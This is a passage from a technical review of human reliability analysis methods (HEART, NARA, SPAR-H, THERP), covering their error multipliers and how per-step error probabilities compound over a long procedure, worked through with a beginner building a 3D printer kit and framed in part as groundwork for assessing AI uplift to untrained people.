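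The choice of task type matters even more. If the analyst thinks the work needs real understanding and skill, type C applies and the nominal HEP is 0.16. The same three factors then give 6.5, which is impossible for a probability. Type D gives 3.6 and the miscellaneous type gives 1.2. The formula doesn't cap the product at 1, so the analyst has to read all three results as near-certain failure. Of the task types that might plausibly describe a beginner's work, only type F gives a result below 1 when all three conditions apply.

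The descriptions of types A and B already include unfamiliarity and a lack of procedures, so an analyst who starts from 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task should not also multiply by 17 for unfamiliarity.

The nominal HEP is also uncertain. Multiplying the bounds for type F by the same three factors gives a range from 0.03 to 0.28. This range is a rough guide because, as Chandler and colleagues point out, HEART has no instructions for adjusting the bounds once conditions apply. They rate HEART's sensitivity as high, because a small change in how someone describes the work can lead to a different task type, and its reproducibility as low.

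Salmon and colleagues likewise report that analysts have little published guidance on choosing the proportions and vary considerably in how they do it. Aghaei and colleagues describe a series of attempts to improve this step and add their own, in which each expert gives both a proportion and a level of confidence in it. The calculation gives more weight to confident and better qualified experts. This method combines the experts' opinions more neatly, but it still relies on those opinions to set the proportions.

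### The 2016 review

Williams set the original multipliers when there were no easily searched databases. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) checked them against three decades of later research. They went through some 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources, including 8,000 papers from the annual meetings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

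To qualify, a study needed at least 10 participants in each condition, a sample that resembled the working population, and usable counts of errors. Bell and Williams left out studies that measured only reaction time or some other aspect of performance, because converting those results to error rates would have required further assumptions. Only 180 papers qualified. For each error-producing condition, Bell and Williams looked at how the results clustered and estimated the worst case, using their judgement about outliers.

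They kept 32 of the 38 conditions as they were, revised six and added two. These are the changes:

| Condition | Original | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Inconsistent displays and procedures | 1.2 | 3 |
| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 |
| Each unnecessary extra team member | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| Loss of sleep | 1.1 | 1.2 per 24 hours |
| Age, in tasks of recall, recognition and detection | 1.02 | 1.16 per ten years |
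| Distraction or interruption | none | up to 4 |
| Time of day | none | 2.4 |

The evidence behind some of these changes is thin. For stress, Bell and Williams found only a few studies with numbers. In one, the more anxious participants made 2.2 times as many errors as the less anxious, though this is not quite the same as comparing people in a frightening situation with people in an ordinary one. The ratios in others ranged from 1.02 to 1.7. Bell and Williams settled on 2 as a prudent figure until better evidence appears.

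In the experiments, distraction made errors two to four times as likely. This surprised the researchers, who had thought that a serious interruption might make errors hundreds of times as likely.

The multipliers of 17 for unfamiliarity and 3 for inexperience are among those that Bell and Williams left unchanged. This is weaker support than it seems, because they kept a multiplier if new studies agreed with it or if no new study challenged it. For example, they kept the one for a conflict between short-term and long-term objectives, although they say nobody has studied it systematically. Williams was also reviewing his own method, and his company paid part of the cost.

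The rule about participants requires them to resemble workers in general, but they need not be trained in the task they perform. The evidence on extra team members, for example, came from candidates taking a driving test, who failed 1.29 times as often when another candidate was in the car. Some of HEART's multipliers may therefore carry over to guided beginners better than THERP's figures do. But a study of stress or distraction compares similar people in different conditions, so it cannot show how much worse an untrained person performs than a trained one. The analyst still depends on the factors for inexperience and unfamiliarity to estimate that difference.

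### A nuclear version with different multipliers

In 2005, Barry Kirwan and colleagues published Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA), a revision of HEART for nuclear plants. It uses the same formula as HEART but has fourteen task types instead of nine, and it takes their nominal HEPs from a database of human errors. That database is not public, and Bell and Holroyd list NARA itself as proprietary.

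Chandler and colleagues give part of NARA's list of conditions. The multiplier for time pressure is 11, as in HEART, and the multiplier for unfamiliarity is 20, slightly higher than in HEART. The multiplier for inexperience is 8, compared with 3 in HEART. The multiplier for a poor environment differs even more. It is 1.15 in the original HEART, 2 after the 2016 review and 8 in NARA.

One of NARA's task types is starting or reconfiguring a system from a local control panel by following procedures, with feedback. Its nominal HEP is 0.003, the same as HEART's type F. If the proportions are 1 for inexperience and 0.5 each for unfamiliarity and stress (which has a multiplier of 2 in NARA), the factors are 8, 10.5 and 1.5, and the HEP is 0.38. This is three times the HEART result for the same beginner with the same proportions. If the work needs special equipment and perhaps some assembly, the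 nominal HEP is 0.03 and the product again exceeds 1.

### Are the absolute values reliable?

Critics of HEART have often accepted it as a way of comparing situations but doubted that its probabilities are accurate. Williams partly conceded this. Chandler and colleagues quote his 1988 statement that the conditions and their data "cannot be regarded as definitive", although they came from experiments and studies of real errors. Williams also reported that the nuclear industry was withholding its endorsement, partly because he had not published the database behind the method.

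Williams nevertheless defended the absolute figures, writing that assessors had found the predictions "helpful in both an absolute and relative sense". In early tests, most estimates were within a factor of 10 of the measured value, and they tended to be slightly too high, as he had intended.

Bell and Williams argue that any doubts are about the size of each condition's effect, and that its existence and its rank relative to the others are well supported. Time pressure clearly causes more errors than boredom, even if the true factors are not 11 and 1.4. This is a good defence of HEART for a plant manager choosing between clearer displays and longer shifts for checking, but it helps much less in estimating a guided beginner's absolute success rate.

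In a plant safety assessment, the tendency to overestimate HEPs leads engineers to add protection they may not need. In an assessment of whether AI could enable untrained people to do dangerous technical work, it would make those people seem less capable than they are and so understate the risk.

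## SPAR-H: action, diagnosis and eight multipliers

SPAR-H leaves the analyst fewer choices than HEART, because each of its eight PSFs has only a few fixed levels. Engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory released the first version in 1995 for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because a THERP analysis took a lot of training and time. The current version dates from 2005. SPAR-H estimates the HEP for a human failure event, so its figures may not suit single steps.

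### Action and diagnosis

The nominal HEP is 0.001 for action and 0.01 for diagnosis. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) defines action as simple execution, such as pressing a button or turning a dial, where errors are slips and lapses. Diagnosis covers all the thinking involved, from making sense of confusing instruments to merely deciding to act.

Most events involve both diagnosis and action, so the analyst normally calculates an HEP for each and adds the two. With every factor at its normal level, the total is 0.011, and over nine tenths of it comes from diagnosis. Whaley and colleagues accept leaving diagnosis out if the risk model already has a separate event for it, and otherwise want a justification. For a guided beginner, the total HEP depends a good deal on how much of the diagnosis the AI instructor takes over.

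*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the nominal value of 0.01 to THERP's figure for a control room crew with 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. The nominal value of 0.001 comes from the 1975 reactor study's estimate for switch errors and from several THERP entries, including the one for a clearly labelled valve set apart from others.

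Another of those entries is the HEP for a short written procedure. THERP's figure for a list of more than ten items is 0.003, but SPAR-H's developers used the lower value because plant procedures are often shorter than that. By THERP's figures, SPAR-H's starting point for action could be too low by a factor of three for a procedure of several hundred steps.

### The eight factors

The factors are available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (the design of displays, controls and tools), fitness for duty, and work processes (planning, communication and supervision). These are the multipliers for the four that matter most for a beginner:

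| Factor | Level | Action | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and training | Low | 3 | 10 |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| | High | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stress | Extreme | 5 | 5 |
| | High | 2 | 2 |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| Complexity | High | 5 | 5 |
| | Moderate | 2 | 2 |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| | Obvious diagnosis | – | 0.1 |
| Procedures | Not available | 50 | 50 |
| | Incomplete | 20 | 20 |
| | Available, but poor | 5 | 5 |
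| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| | Designed to aid diagnosis | – | 0.5 |

A procedure is incomplete if it lacks information the worker needs, and poor if it is ambiguous, inaccurate or hard to use. By these figures, incomplete instructions increase the chance of error much more than being new to the job does.

Among the other factors, poor ergonomics multiplies the HEP by 10, and missing or misleading instruments multiply it by 50. Degraded fitness, for example from fatigue or a fever, multiplies it by 5. Poor work processes multiply it by 5 for action and 2 for diagnosis. If there is too little time to do the task at all, or the person is unfit to do it, the HEP is 1.

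Analysts change a factor from its nominal level only if it really affects the outcome and they know enough to judge it. In a conference paper with the same title, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012) add that analysts should rate the factors separately for action and diagnosis, since a situation can be hard to understand but easy to act on.

If the analyst has too little information about a factor, its multiplier is 1. This default is reasonable for a licensed operator in a regulated plant, about whom a lot is known in advance. It is riskier for a beginner, because every unknown counts as normal plant conditions.

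### What counts as low experience

The 2005 manual defines low experience as "less than 6 months of experience and/or training". Whaley and colleagues specify that the experience must be relevant. They do not treat six months as a firm limit, because someone who has trained well for five months may be better qualified than someone who has trained occasionally for years. They also consider experience and training together, so good training can make up for a short time in the job.

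The low level therefore includes a person who has never seen the equipment, and may include an operator five months into a training course. The multipliers for both are 3 for action and 10 for diagnosis. Read literally, SPAR-H's definition includes people with no training, unlike THERP's novice and HEART's inexperienced worker, who have finished theirs. But it includes them only because SPAR-H has no lower level. The rest of the definition is about practice in the required tasks and exposure to abnormal conditions, which suggests that the developers were thinking of plant staff.

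The 1995 version rated experience and training separately, with the same multipliers for action and diagnosis:

| | Good training | Poor training |
|---|---|---|
| High experience | 0.5 | 5 |
| Low experience | 1 | 10 |

In this version, poor training makes errors ten times as likely, whatever the person's experience, while low experience makes them only twice as likely. Later versions merged training and experience into one scale. Someone with little experience but good training was placed at the nominal level, and the low level replaced the worst cell of the old table.

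Boring and Blackman map both of SPAR-H's multipliers for poor training to THERP's row for dynamic tasks under a heavy task load, where the multiplier is 5 for a skilled worker and 10 for a novice. Most of that 10 comes from the workload, since the novice is only twice as likely to err as the skilled worker. SPAR-H has a separate multiplier for stress, so an analyst who applies both the training and stress multipliers may count some of the stress twice.

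The developers later reduced the multiplier for action to 3 and kept 10 for diagnosis. Boring and Blackman describe this as a refinement by expert judgement, meant to lower values that were too pessimistic and increase effects that earlier versions had understated. In their comparison with THERP, they give that method's factor for inexperience as 2 for both kinds of task. The 3 and the 10 therefore rest on the judgement of nuclear plant specialists, who had little reason to think about people with no training.

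### Combining the factors

The analyst multiplies the nominal HEP by the multipliers for all eight factors. If low experience is the only problem, the HEP is 0.003 for action and 0.1 for diagnosis.

As in HEART, the product can exceed 1. The 2005 worksheets therefore include a correction for cases in which three or more factors are negative, meaning that they make errors more likely:

HEP = nominal × M / (nominal × (M − 1) + 1)

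Here M is the product of all the multipliers. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds of an error, rather than its probability, by M. The nominal HEP for diagnosis is 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99. If M is 100, the odds become 100 to 99, which is a probability of just over one half. The probability stays below 1 however large M is.

Suppose a person with low experience is under high stress and doing a highly complex task. For action, M is 3 × 2 × 5 = 30, and the HEP is 0.03/1.029, or about 0.029. For diagnosis, M is 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, and the HEP is 1/1.99, or about 0.50. The table below shows how the estimate builds up. Adding the two HEPs would double-count cases in which both parts fail, which matters when the HEPs are large, so the last column subtracts their product from their sum.

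| Factors rated as negative | Action | Diagnosis | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Low experience | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Low experience, high stress | 0.006 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Low experience, high stress, high complexity | 0.029 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Because the correction applies only when at least three factors are negative, adding a third may not raise the HEP. With low experience and high complexity but no unusual stress, two factors are negative, and the HEP for diagnosis is 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.50. High stress adds a third negative factor, which triggers the correction, and the HEP stays at 0.50.

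Whaley and colleagues instead say to apply the correction when the product would otherwise exceed 1. This covers some cases that the worksheets miss. A person with low experience and no procedures has only two negative factors, but the uncorrected HEP for diagnosis is 5, and the formula reduces it to 0.83. In the case with three factors, however, the uncorrected product is exactly 1. Read literally, their rule leaves it at 1, which means certain failure, while the worksheets' rule reduces it to an even chance.

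### Counting inexperience more than once

Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count one problem under several factors. A task that is simple for a trained crew may be very complex for a beginner, but if the analyst has already rated experience as low, the complexity rating should leave out any difficulty that comes from inexperience. The same problem arises with stress, because Whaley and colleagues reserve its upper levels for situations outside the operators' experience or training, and a beginner is in such a situation from the first step.

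An analyst could thus rate a beginner badly on all three factors for the same reason. The HEP for action would then be 0.029 when it should be 0.003. HEART has a similar problem with inexperience and unfamiliarity, but SPAR-H at least has a rule against this double counting.

The rule is hard to follow because the definitions overlap. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, cite an analysis by Boring in which SPAR-H ratings for available time and stress had a correlation of 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action. Some correlation is natural, because a shortage of time causes stress. But Laumann and Rasmussen point out that the guidelines are also inconsistent about which of the two covers a feeling of time pressure, so analysts can easily count the same pressure twice.

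Even with perfect ratings, multiplying them may be wrong. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not multiply in real work and may not be independent. They leave it to future studies to test how well SPAR-H's combinations of factors match human performance. This matters more for beginners than for operators, because operators usually have only one or two factors against them.

### Plenty of time

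Available time can lower an HEP by more than inexperience raises it. The multiplier is 10 for barely enough time, 0.1 for extra time and 0.01 for expansive time. For diagnosis, expansive time means more than twice as long as the task normally needs and more than 30 minutes.

A beginner at a workbench with the whole afternoon free might well qualify for the 0.01 time multiplier. The HEP for diagnosis would then be 0.01 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.001, a tenth of the figure for a trained operator with a normal amount of time. For action it would be 0.00003. Spare time alone seems unlikely to make an untrained person so reliable. Time helps people who can tell that something is wrong and know how to look for the cause, and a beginner may lack both abilities.

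Whaley and colleagues note that the operators at Three Mile Island had many hours and still made mistakes, and that the real concern is an error that cannot be corrected afterwards. They suggest a minimum of 0.00001 for any single HEP, because at lower values events that analysts normally ignore, such as the operator having a heart attack, would start to dominate. They associate HEPs as low as one in a million only with highly skilled, repetitive work, such as taking weapons apart.

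An obvious diagnosis also has a multiplier of 0.1, but a beginner cannot easily benefit from it because it requires a single event, clear signs, and a situation the person has met before, at least in training.

### Dependence between events

SPAR-H uses the same five levels of dependence as THERP but applies them to whole human failure events. Analysts using THERP assume dependence between small steps unless they can justify leaving it out, whereas Whaley and colleagues want a reason for including it between larger events.

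One error usually leads to another because a wrong idea persists from one event to the next. If operators have misunderstood what is happening in the plant, every action based on that misunderstanding is likely to be wrong. New information can stop further errors if it is clear enough to change the operators' minds, while misleading or absent feedback reinforces the misunderstanding.

A beginner who misidentifies a part could make the same mistake at every later step that uses it. The number of wrong steps would then overstate the number of separate misunderstandings.

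### Where the multipliers came from

Boring and Blackman wrote their paper because the SPAR-H manuals did not clearly explain the origin of the multipliers. Blackman had helped to develop the method, so the account is first-hand but not independent. It traces the main values as follows:

| Multiplier | Origin |
|---|---|
| Stress: 2 and 5 | THERP's multipliers for skilled workers in step-by-step tasks |
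| Complexity: 2 and 5 | THERP's HEPs for responding to four and six alarms at once |
| Procedures: 5, 20 and 50 | THERP's HEPs for errors in using written procedures, with changes |
| Ergonomics: 10 and 50 | THERP's HEPs for unclear labels and for controls that work against expectation |
| Time: 10, 0.1 and 0.01 | THERP's HEPs for diagnosis within 20 minutes, an hour and a day |
| Degraded fitness: 5 | HEART, with a slightly higher value |
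| Poor work processes: 5 and 2 | HEART and expert judgement |
| Good work processes: 0.5 and 0.8 | CREAM, a European method from 1998, and expert judgement |
| Low experience: 3 and 10 | Expert judgement |

Some of these multipliers come from work very unlike a beginner's. The multiplier of 5 for a highly complex task comes from THERP's figures for an operator facing six alarms, and SPAR-H applies it to any task with many variables and much ambiguity. Assembling an unfamiliar machine might be complex in that sense, but the alarm figures don't show that such complexity makes errors five times as likely.

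The match for procedures is also loose. The multiplier of 5 for a poor procedure corresponds to a THERP value of 0.003, which describes a long list with proper check-off or a short one without it, and either could be well written. The multiplier of 50 for having no procedure corresponds to THERP's 0.05 for a worker who has written instructions and ignores them. That worker presumably knows the job well enough to try it from memory, so a beginner with no instructions would probably do much worse.

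THERP contains little about conditions that improve performance, so most of the multipliers below 1 came from expert judgement. Boring and Blackman state that these have no direct link to empirical data. The exceptions are the multipliers for available time, which follow THERP's figures for diagnosis.

### Agreement with THERP

Because so much of SPAR-H comes from THERP, similar results from the two methods are only weak evidence that either is right. For a novice diagnosing a fault under extreme stress, THERP gives an HEP of 0.50, and SPAR-H gives 0.01 × 10 × 5, which is also 0.50. But the 0.01 is a THERP figure for diagnosis, the 5 is THERP's stress multiplier, and the 10 first entered SPAR-H from the same THERP table as the 5. If Swain and Guttmann misjudged the effect of stress, both results are wrong.

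For a novice doing step-by-step work in calm conditions, THERP's multiplier is 1 and SPAR-H's is 3 for action tasks. The 3 comes from expert judgement, not new measurements. HEART is a more independent check because Williams drew on a wider range of experiments, though a few of SPAR-H's values also come from HEART.

Boring and Blackman write that the approach "does not guarantee valid HEP estimates" and that its main data sources can be wrong and do not apply to every situation. They recommend checking results against the plant's history, other analyses and expert opinion. For guided beginners there is no plant history, and a THERP analysis would mostly repeat the same assumptions.

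### Changes proposed for the petroleum industry

Laumann and Rasmussen, two researchers in Trondheim, set out to adapt SPAR-H for accidents on oil and gas installations. They reviewed research on the factors, interviewed consultants who had used the method in the industry, and read some of the resulting analyses. They present their proposals as work in progress.

They consider the multiplier of 10 for low experience very low, both in comparison with HEART and because training is among the most important things an organisation can improve. They propose these levels instead:

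| Experience and training | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Mismatch with the task or scenario | Certain failure |
| No training on the task and scenario | 50 |
| Some, but low | 10 |
| Nominal | 1 |
| Extensive | 0.5 |

Unlike the 2005 version, this scale separates people with a little training from people with none. The proposal uses the same multipliers for action and diagnosis. A multiplier of 50 raises the HEP to 0.05 for action and 0.5 for diagnosis, compared with 0.003 and 0.1 in SPAR-H. For action, an untrained person would be about 17 times as likely to err as SPAR-H predicts.

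Even this level describes a petroleum worker who knows the plant and its tools. The multiplier of 50 is only a suggestion, and Laumann and Rasmussen want experts to set the final multipliers after a review of the research.

They also want to define experience by how often a person has done or practised the task, instead of by months in the job. They cite a 1995 meta-analysis of experience and job performance by Quinones, Ford and Teachout. Performance had a correlation of 0.43 with the amount of experience and 0.41 with experience of the specific task, both stronger than its correlation with time in the job. By this definition, a beginner who repeats the same step forty times in an afternoon gains relevant experience, even though one afternoon barely counts towards the six-month limit.

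The proposal combines the quality and use of procedures into one factor. In SPAR-H, having no procedure multiplies the HEP by 50, but failing to use an existing one counts as a poor work process, with a multiplier of at most 5. Laumann and Rasmussen find this illogical, since the worker is without instructions either way, and give both cases a multiplier of 50. They raise the multiplier for poor procedures from 5 to 20, and treat failure as certain when operators follow strongly misleading procedures. They don't reduce the HEP for good procedures, because a high-risk industry should have them anyway.

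They narrow stress to the fear of harm, and treat failure as certain when the operator's life is in immediate danger. They consider the 0.01 multiplier for expansive time very optimistic, and set the lowest time multiplier at 0.1. With this minimum and the multiplier of 50, the HEP for diagnosis by an untrained person with plenty of time is 0.05, compared with 0.001 in the 2005 version.

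## From error per step to success over a long procedure

THERP, HEART and SPAR-H each produce an HEP for a single task. A guided beginner must complete hundreds of tasks in a row, so even a small HEP can make an error-free run unlikely. The calculated chance of success depends heavily on a few assumptions.

### The compounding formula

In the strictest case, every step has the same HEP, p, and a single error at any step spoils the result. Nobody corrects errors, and the steps are independent. The chance of getting the first step right is 1 − p, the chance of getting the first two right is (1 − p)², and for n steps

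success = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

where e is about 2.718. The approximation is close when p is small. The product np is the average number of errors per run, and it determines nearly everything. With an average of one error per run, 37% of runs contain none. With an average of 0.7, half of them do.

If the steps have different HEPs, the analyst multiplies their chances of success, or approximates the result by using the sum of the HEPs in place of np. In Bell and Swain's emergency procedure, the nine errors that count as failures have HEPs that add up to 0.084. The approximation gives a success probability of 0.919, and multiplying the nine chances of success gives 0.918.

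This table shows the chance of completing a procedure without an error:

| HEP per step | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.003 | 86% | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 37% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 0.03 | 22% | 5% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |

Human error probabilities for skilled actions usually range from 0.001 to 0.01 per step. At 0.01, a person still succeeds more often than not on a 50-step procedure, but succeeds less than once in a hundred tries on a 500-step procedure. At 0.001, a person succeeds on the 500-step procedure about three times in five.

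The formula also works in reverse. The HEP needed for a given chance of success is about −ln(success)/n:

| Steps | HEP for 50% success | HEP for 90% success | HEP for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 200 | 0.0035 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| 500 | 0.0014 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |

To have a 50% chance of completing a 200-step procedure without error, a person needs an HEP of about 0.0035 per step. A 90% chance requires about 0.0005. A 99% chance requires about 0.00005, half the HEP that Bell and Swain suggest for turning a two-position switch the wrong way. People who regularly complete procedures of this length must be correcting errors along the way, or making errors that don't matter.

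### A machine kit with 200 steps

Suppose a beginner assembles and calibrates a desktop 3D printer from a kit, following instructions given one at a time. In 180 plain steps, the beginner finds a named part and fits it in a marked place, or plugs a labelled cable into a labelled socket. The other 20 steps need judgement, such as deciding whether the frame is square, a belt is tight enough or the first layer of plastic has stuck properly.

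These are the results for the 180 plain steps alone, using each method's allowance for inexperience:

| Method | Assumptions | HEP per step | Success over 180 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP, ordinary task load | 0.001 for leaving the step out, 0.003 for choosing the wrong one of several similar parts | 0.004 | 49% |
| THERP, heavy task load | The same, multiplied by 4 for a novice | 0.016 | 5% |
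| HEART | Task type F, with inexperience fully present | 0.009 | 20% |
| SPAR-H | Action, with low experience | 0.003 | 58% |

Without the heavy task load, the HEPs differ by no more than a factor of three, which is close agreement for human reliability analysis. The success rates still range from 20% to 58%, because compounding magnifies small differences. The uncertainty within a single method is just as serious. An error factor of 3 puts THERP's 0.004 between 0.0013 and 0.012. The beginner succeeds 79% of the time if the true value is at the low end of that range for every step, and 11% of the time if it is at the high end.

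THERP's 0.004 also covers only two types of error. A beginner who picks up the right bracket can still fit it backwards, and each additional type of error increases the HEP for the step.

### The weight of the judgement steps

SPAR-H gives an error probability of 0.1 for diagnosis by someone with low experience. The chance of getting 20 such steps right is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Multiplying this by the 58% chance of getting the plain steps right gives an overall chance of success of about 7%.

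The judgement steps are a tenth of the procedure but account for most of the failures. On average the beginner makes 2 errors in them and about 0.5 in the 180 plain steps. A single judgement step reduces the chance of success as much as 35 plain steps do. Eliminating every error in the plain steps would raise the chance of success to only 12%, while eliminating every error in the judgement steps would raise it to 58%.

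The manufacturer could therefore help more by removing judgements than by improving labels. If aids such as a belt-tension gauge and a jig for squaring the frame turned ten of the judgement steps into plain ones, the overall success rate would rise from 7% to 20%.

The figure of 0.1 is much less certain than the one for plain steps, because it comes from a control room crew's diagnosis of an abnormal event. Deciding whether a belt is tight is a much smaller problem. If the HEP for each judgement were 0.03, the overall chance of success would be 32%, and at 0.01 it would be 48%. The estimate therefore depends more on how often beginners misjudge what they see than on anything else in the example.

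The judgements may also depend on each other. A beginner who has the wrong idea of "tight" will probably apply it to every belt. If the 20 judgement steps rely on only five ideas, and the beginner gets each idea either right every time or wrong every time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the chance of success over the whole procedure is 34%.

### Dividing the work into steps, tasks or events

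Only THERP's figures in the example are meant for single steps, so compounding the HEPs from HEART and SPAR-H may count the same errors many times over. The results for the printer kit depend on the division as follows:

| Division of the work | HEART, plain steps only | SPAR-H, all steps |
|---|---|---|
| One task or event | 99% | 90% |
| Ten stages of 20 steps | 91% | 34% |
| Single steps | 20% | 7% |

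The person, the kit and the PSF ratings are the same in every row, so the choice of unit affects the answer more than any multiplier for inexperience.

Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) met this problem when they simulated operators one procedure step at a time in *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events*. The simulated power station loses its outside electricity supply and then its diesel generators. Software calculated an HEP for each of more than fifty steps from the state of the plant at that moment. The steps belonged to two human failure events, with about 25 in each. A typical step had an HEP of 0.0028 in the first event and 0.0041 in the second.

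Boring and colleagues proposed using the median or mean HEP of the steps as the HEP of the event, instead of compounding these values, because they wanted results comparable with the HEPs that analysts normally give for whole events. Compounding would have given the events HEPs of about 0.07 and 0.10, some 24 times as high.

Oddly, averaging gives a procedure of 250 steps the same HEP as one of 25. For a 25-step event, averaging assumes that only about one error in 25 causes the plant to lose the function. That may be reasonable for a crew with alarms and colleagues to help it, but the simulation did not test this assumption. Boring and colleagues present the approach as a first attempt and suggest that checking such HEPs against measurements may be more fruitful than checking them against analysts' estimates.

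Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Simulated Human Error Probability and Its Application to Dynamic Human Failure Events*, examined what happens when an analyst combines three tasks into one SPAR-H event. They drew random PSF ratings for each task 5,000 times and merged them by four rules. In one of their illustrations, the three tasks have stress multipliers of 5, 1 and 5. The event's multiplier is 5 if the analyst takes the highest or the median, 3.7 for the average and 25 for the product. All else being equal, the choice of rule can change the HEP by a factor of nearly seven, even when analysts agree on how stressful each task is.

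In the simulation, the median came closest to the HEPs of the separate tasks, while the highest rating gave much larger values. Herberger and Boring conclude that SPAR-H "breaks down if the task level is not carefully controlled". However, they wanted the event's HEP to resemble those of its tasks, so their work does not establish how the risk should grow with the number of tasks.

Splitting a task into more pieces can raise or lower the estimated probability of failure, and in the European benchmark exercise it lowered it. Each extra piece raises the estimate if any single error is enough for failure, but lowers it if several errors must occur together, such as a wrong setting and a missed check, because the result is multiplied by another small probability. Boring and Joe describe how the organisers eventually gave every team the same list of tasks and the same event tree, because defining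 the event alone had not been enough to make the estimates comparable.

For the printer kit, THERP's figures are the safest to compound. SPAR-H's figure for plain steps is also defensible, because it comes from errors in simple actions. HEART's 0.009 is harder to justify for a single step, because type F describes a whole task. The 20% in the example is probably too pessimistic a reading of HEART.

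### Medians, means and differences between people

THERP's nominal HEPs are usually medians. Bell and Swain assume that the possible values follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, so the mean is higher than the median. With an error factor EF,

mean = median × e^(½ × (ln EF / 1.645)²)

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a normal distribution and its 95th percentile. The mean is 1.25 times the median when the error factor is 3, 1.6 times when it is 5 and 2.7 times when it is 10.

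The mean HEP gives the correct average success rate over many steps whose HEPs vary independently. With an error factor of 3, a plain step with a median HEP of 0.004 has a mean of 0.005, and using the mean lowers the calculated success rate over 180 steps from 49% to 41%.

But the HEPs may not vary independently. Bell and Swain attribute the spread partly to differences in skill and experience between workers and to differences in working conditions. A careful person is likely to be careful at every step, and such differences raise the average success rate.

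If every beginner has the THERP HEP for a heavy task load, 0.016, 5% of them complete the 180 plain steps. If half of them instead have an HEP of 0.004 and the other half 0.028, the average is still 0.016, but the first half succeed 49% of the time and the second half less than 1% of the time, which gives an overall rate of 25%. The overall rate is higher because the second group's extra errors mostly fall in runs that have already failed, while the first group gains many complete runs.

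The following table shows how much this matters if the HEPs follow THERP's lognormal distributions. The second row uses an error factor of 5 instead of 3, a change Bell and Swain make in part of their example because of stress.

| Plain steps in the printer kit | Median HEP at every step | HEPs vary from step to step | HEPs vary from person to person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task load (median 0.004, error factor 3) | 49% | 41% | 47% |
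| Heavy task load (median 0.016, error factor 5) | 5% | 1% | 14% |

Real variation is a mixture of the last two columns. Their results are close when the HEP is low but differ by a factor of about 16 under a heavy task load. Beginners probably vary more than licensed operators do, because operators have all passed the same kind of selection and training.

An average success rate can therefore be misleading in the debate on AI risk. A rate of 5% could mean that everyone has a one in twenty chance, or that one person in twenty can do the work reliably and the rest cannot do it at all. In the second case, those few people would succeed again on the next attempt.

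### Errors that do no harm

The formula assumes that any error makes the whole procedure fail, which is rarely true. In Bell and Swain's emergency procedure, only nine of the 25 errors that the systems specialist classified would cause a failure. If the other 16 had also counted as failures, the estimated probability of failure would have been more than 50% higher.

Much the same is true of a printer kit. A missing cable tie or a screw of the wrong colour makes no difference to the finished machine, while a motor cable in the wrong socket stops it from working. If the same share of errors were harmful, the success rate would rise from 49% to 77% over the plain steps with THERP's figures, and from 7% to 40% over the whole kit with SPAR-H's.

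That share comes from one accident in one reactor, so it is only an illustration. The share also depends on tolerances, since an error that is harmless in a printer that makes toys may matter if the printed parts must be accurate to a tenth of a millimetre.

### Finding and correcting errors

Recovery has a larger effect than any of these corrections. If a check misses a share r of the errors, the HEP for an uncorrected error is p × r, and the chance of success is about e^(−npr). A check that misses one error in ten reduces THERP's 0.004 for a plain step to 0.0004 and raises success over the 180 steps from 49% to 93%. In THERP, a partner who reads out the steps misses half of the errors, which raises success only to 70%.

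At 0.004 per step, about two thirds of the failed builds contain exactly one error. A single good catch would have saved them.

The type of error a check can find matters as much as how many it finds. With SPAR-H's figures for the whole kit, a check that catches nine in ten errors of every type raises the chance of success from 7% to 77%. A check that catches nine in ten slips but no errors of judgement raises it only to 12%. Beginners checking their own work could realistically miss errors of judgement in this way. They can easily see that they have left out a screw, but someone who is wrong about what a square frame looks like will approve a crooked one on a second look.

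Boring and colleagues argue that analysts should consider recovery for each error separately, because analysts who consider it only for a whole event can overlook which errors a given check would catch. For example, a test print will reveal a dead motor at once but may not reveal a bolt that will work loose next month.

Adding checkers helps less when they don't work independently. If three independent checkers each missed one error in ten, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. For checkers who stand over the worker's shoulder, SPAR-H assigns the second checker at least moderate dependence on what came before and the third at least high dependence. At these minimum levels, THERP's equations imply that the second checker misses 23% of the errors the first one missed and the third misses 55% of the rest, so about one error in 80 gets through. Whaley and colleagues explain that dependence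 is likely when the people know and trust each other and the checker has no form to fill in.

A beginner can also test the machine and start again if it doesn't work. With a 49% chance of success per attempt, 86% of beginners would succeed within three attempts. At 7% per attempt, only 20% would. These figures assume that attempts are independent and skill doesn't change. They would be too low if beginners improved with practice, and too high if beginners repeated the same misunderstanding.

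Testing early greatly reduces the number of steps needed. With SPAR-H's figures and a test only at the end, a beginner would need 14 attempts on average, or about 2,800 steps, to produce one working printer. With the same HEPs, a beginner who tests after each stage of 20 steps and repeats only the stages that fail has a 77% chance of success at each stage and needs about 260 steps on average. This assumes that the tests find every error and that the beginner can take a stage apart and rebuild it without damage.

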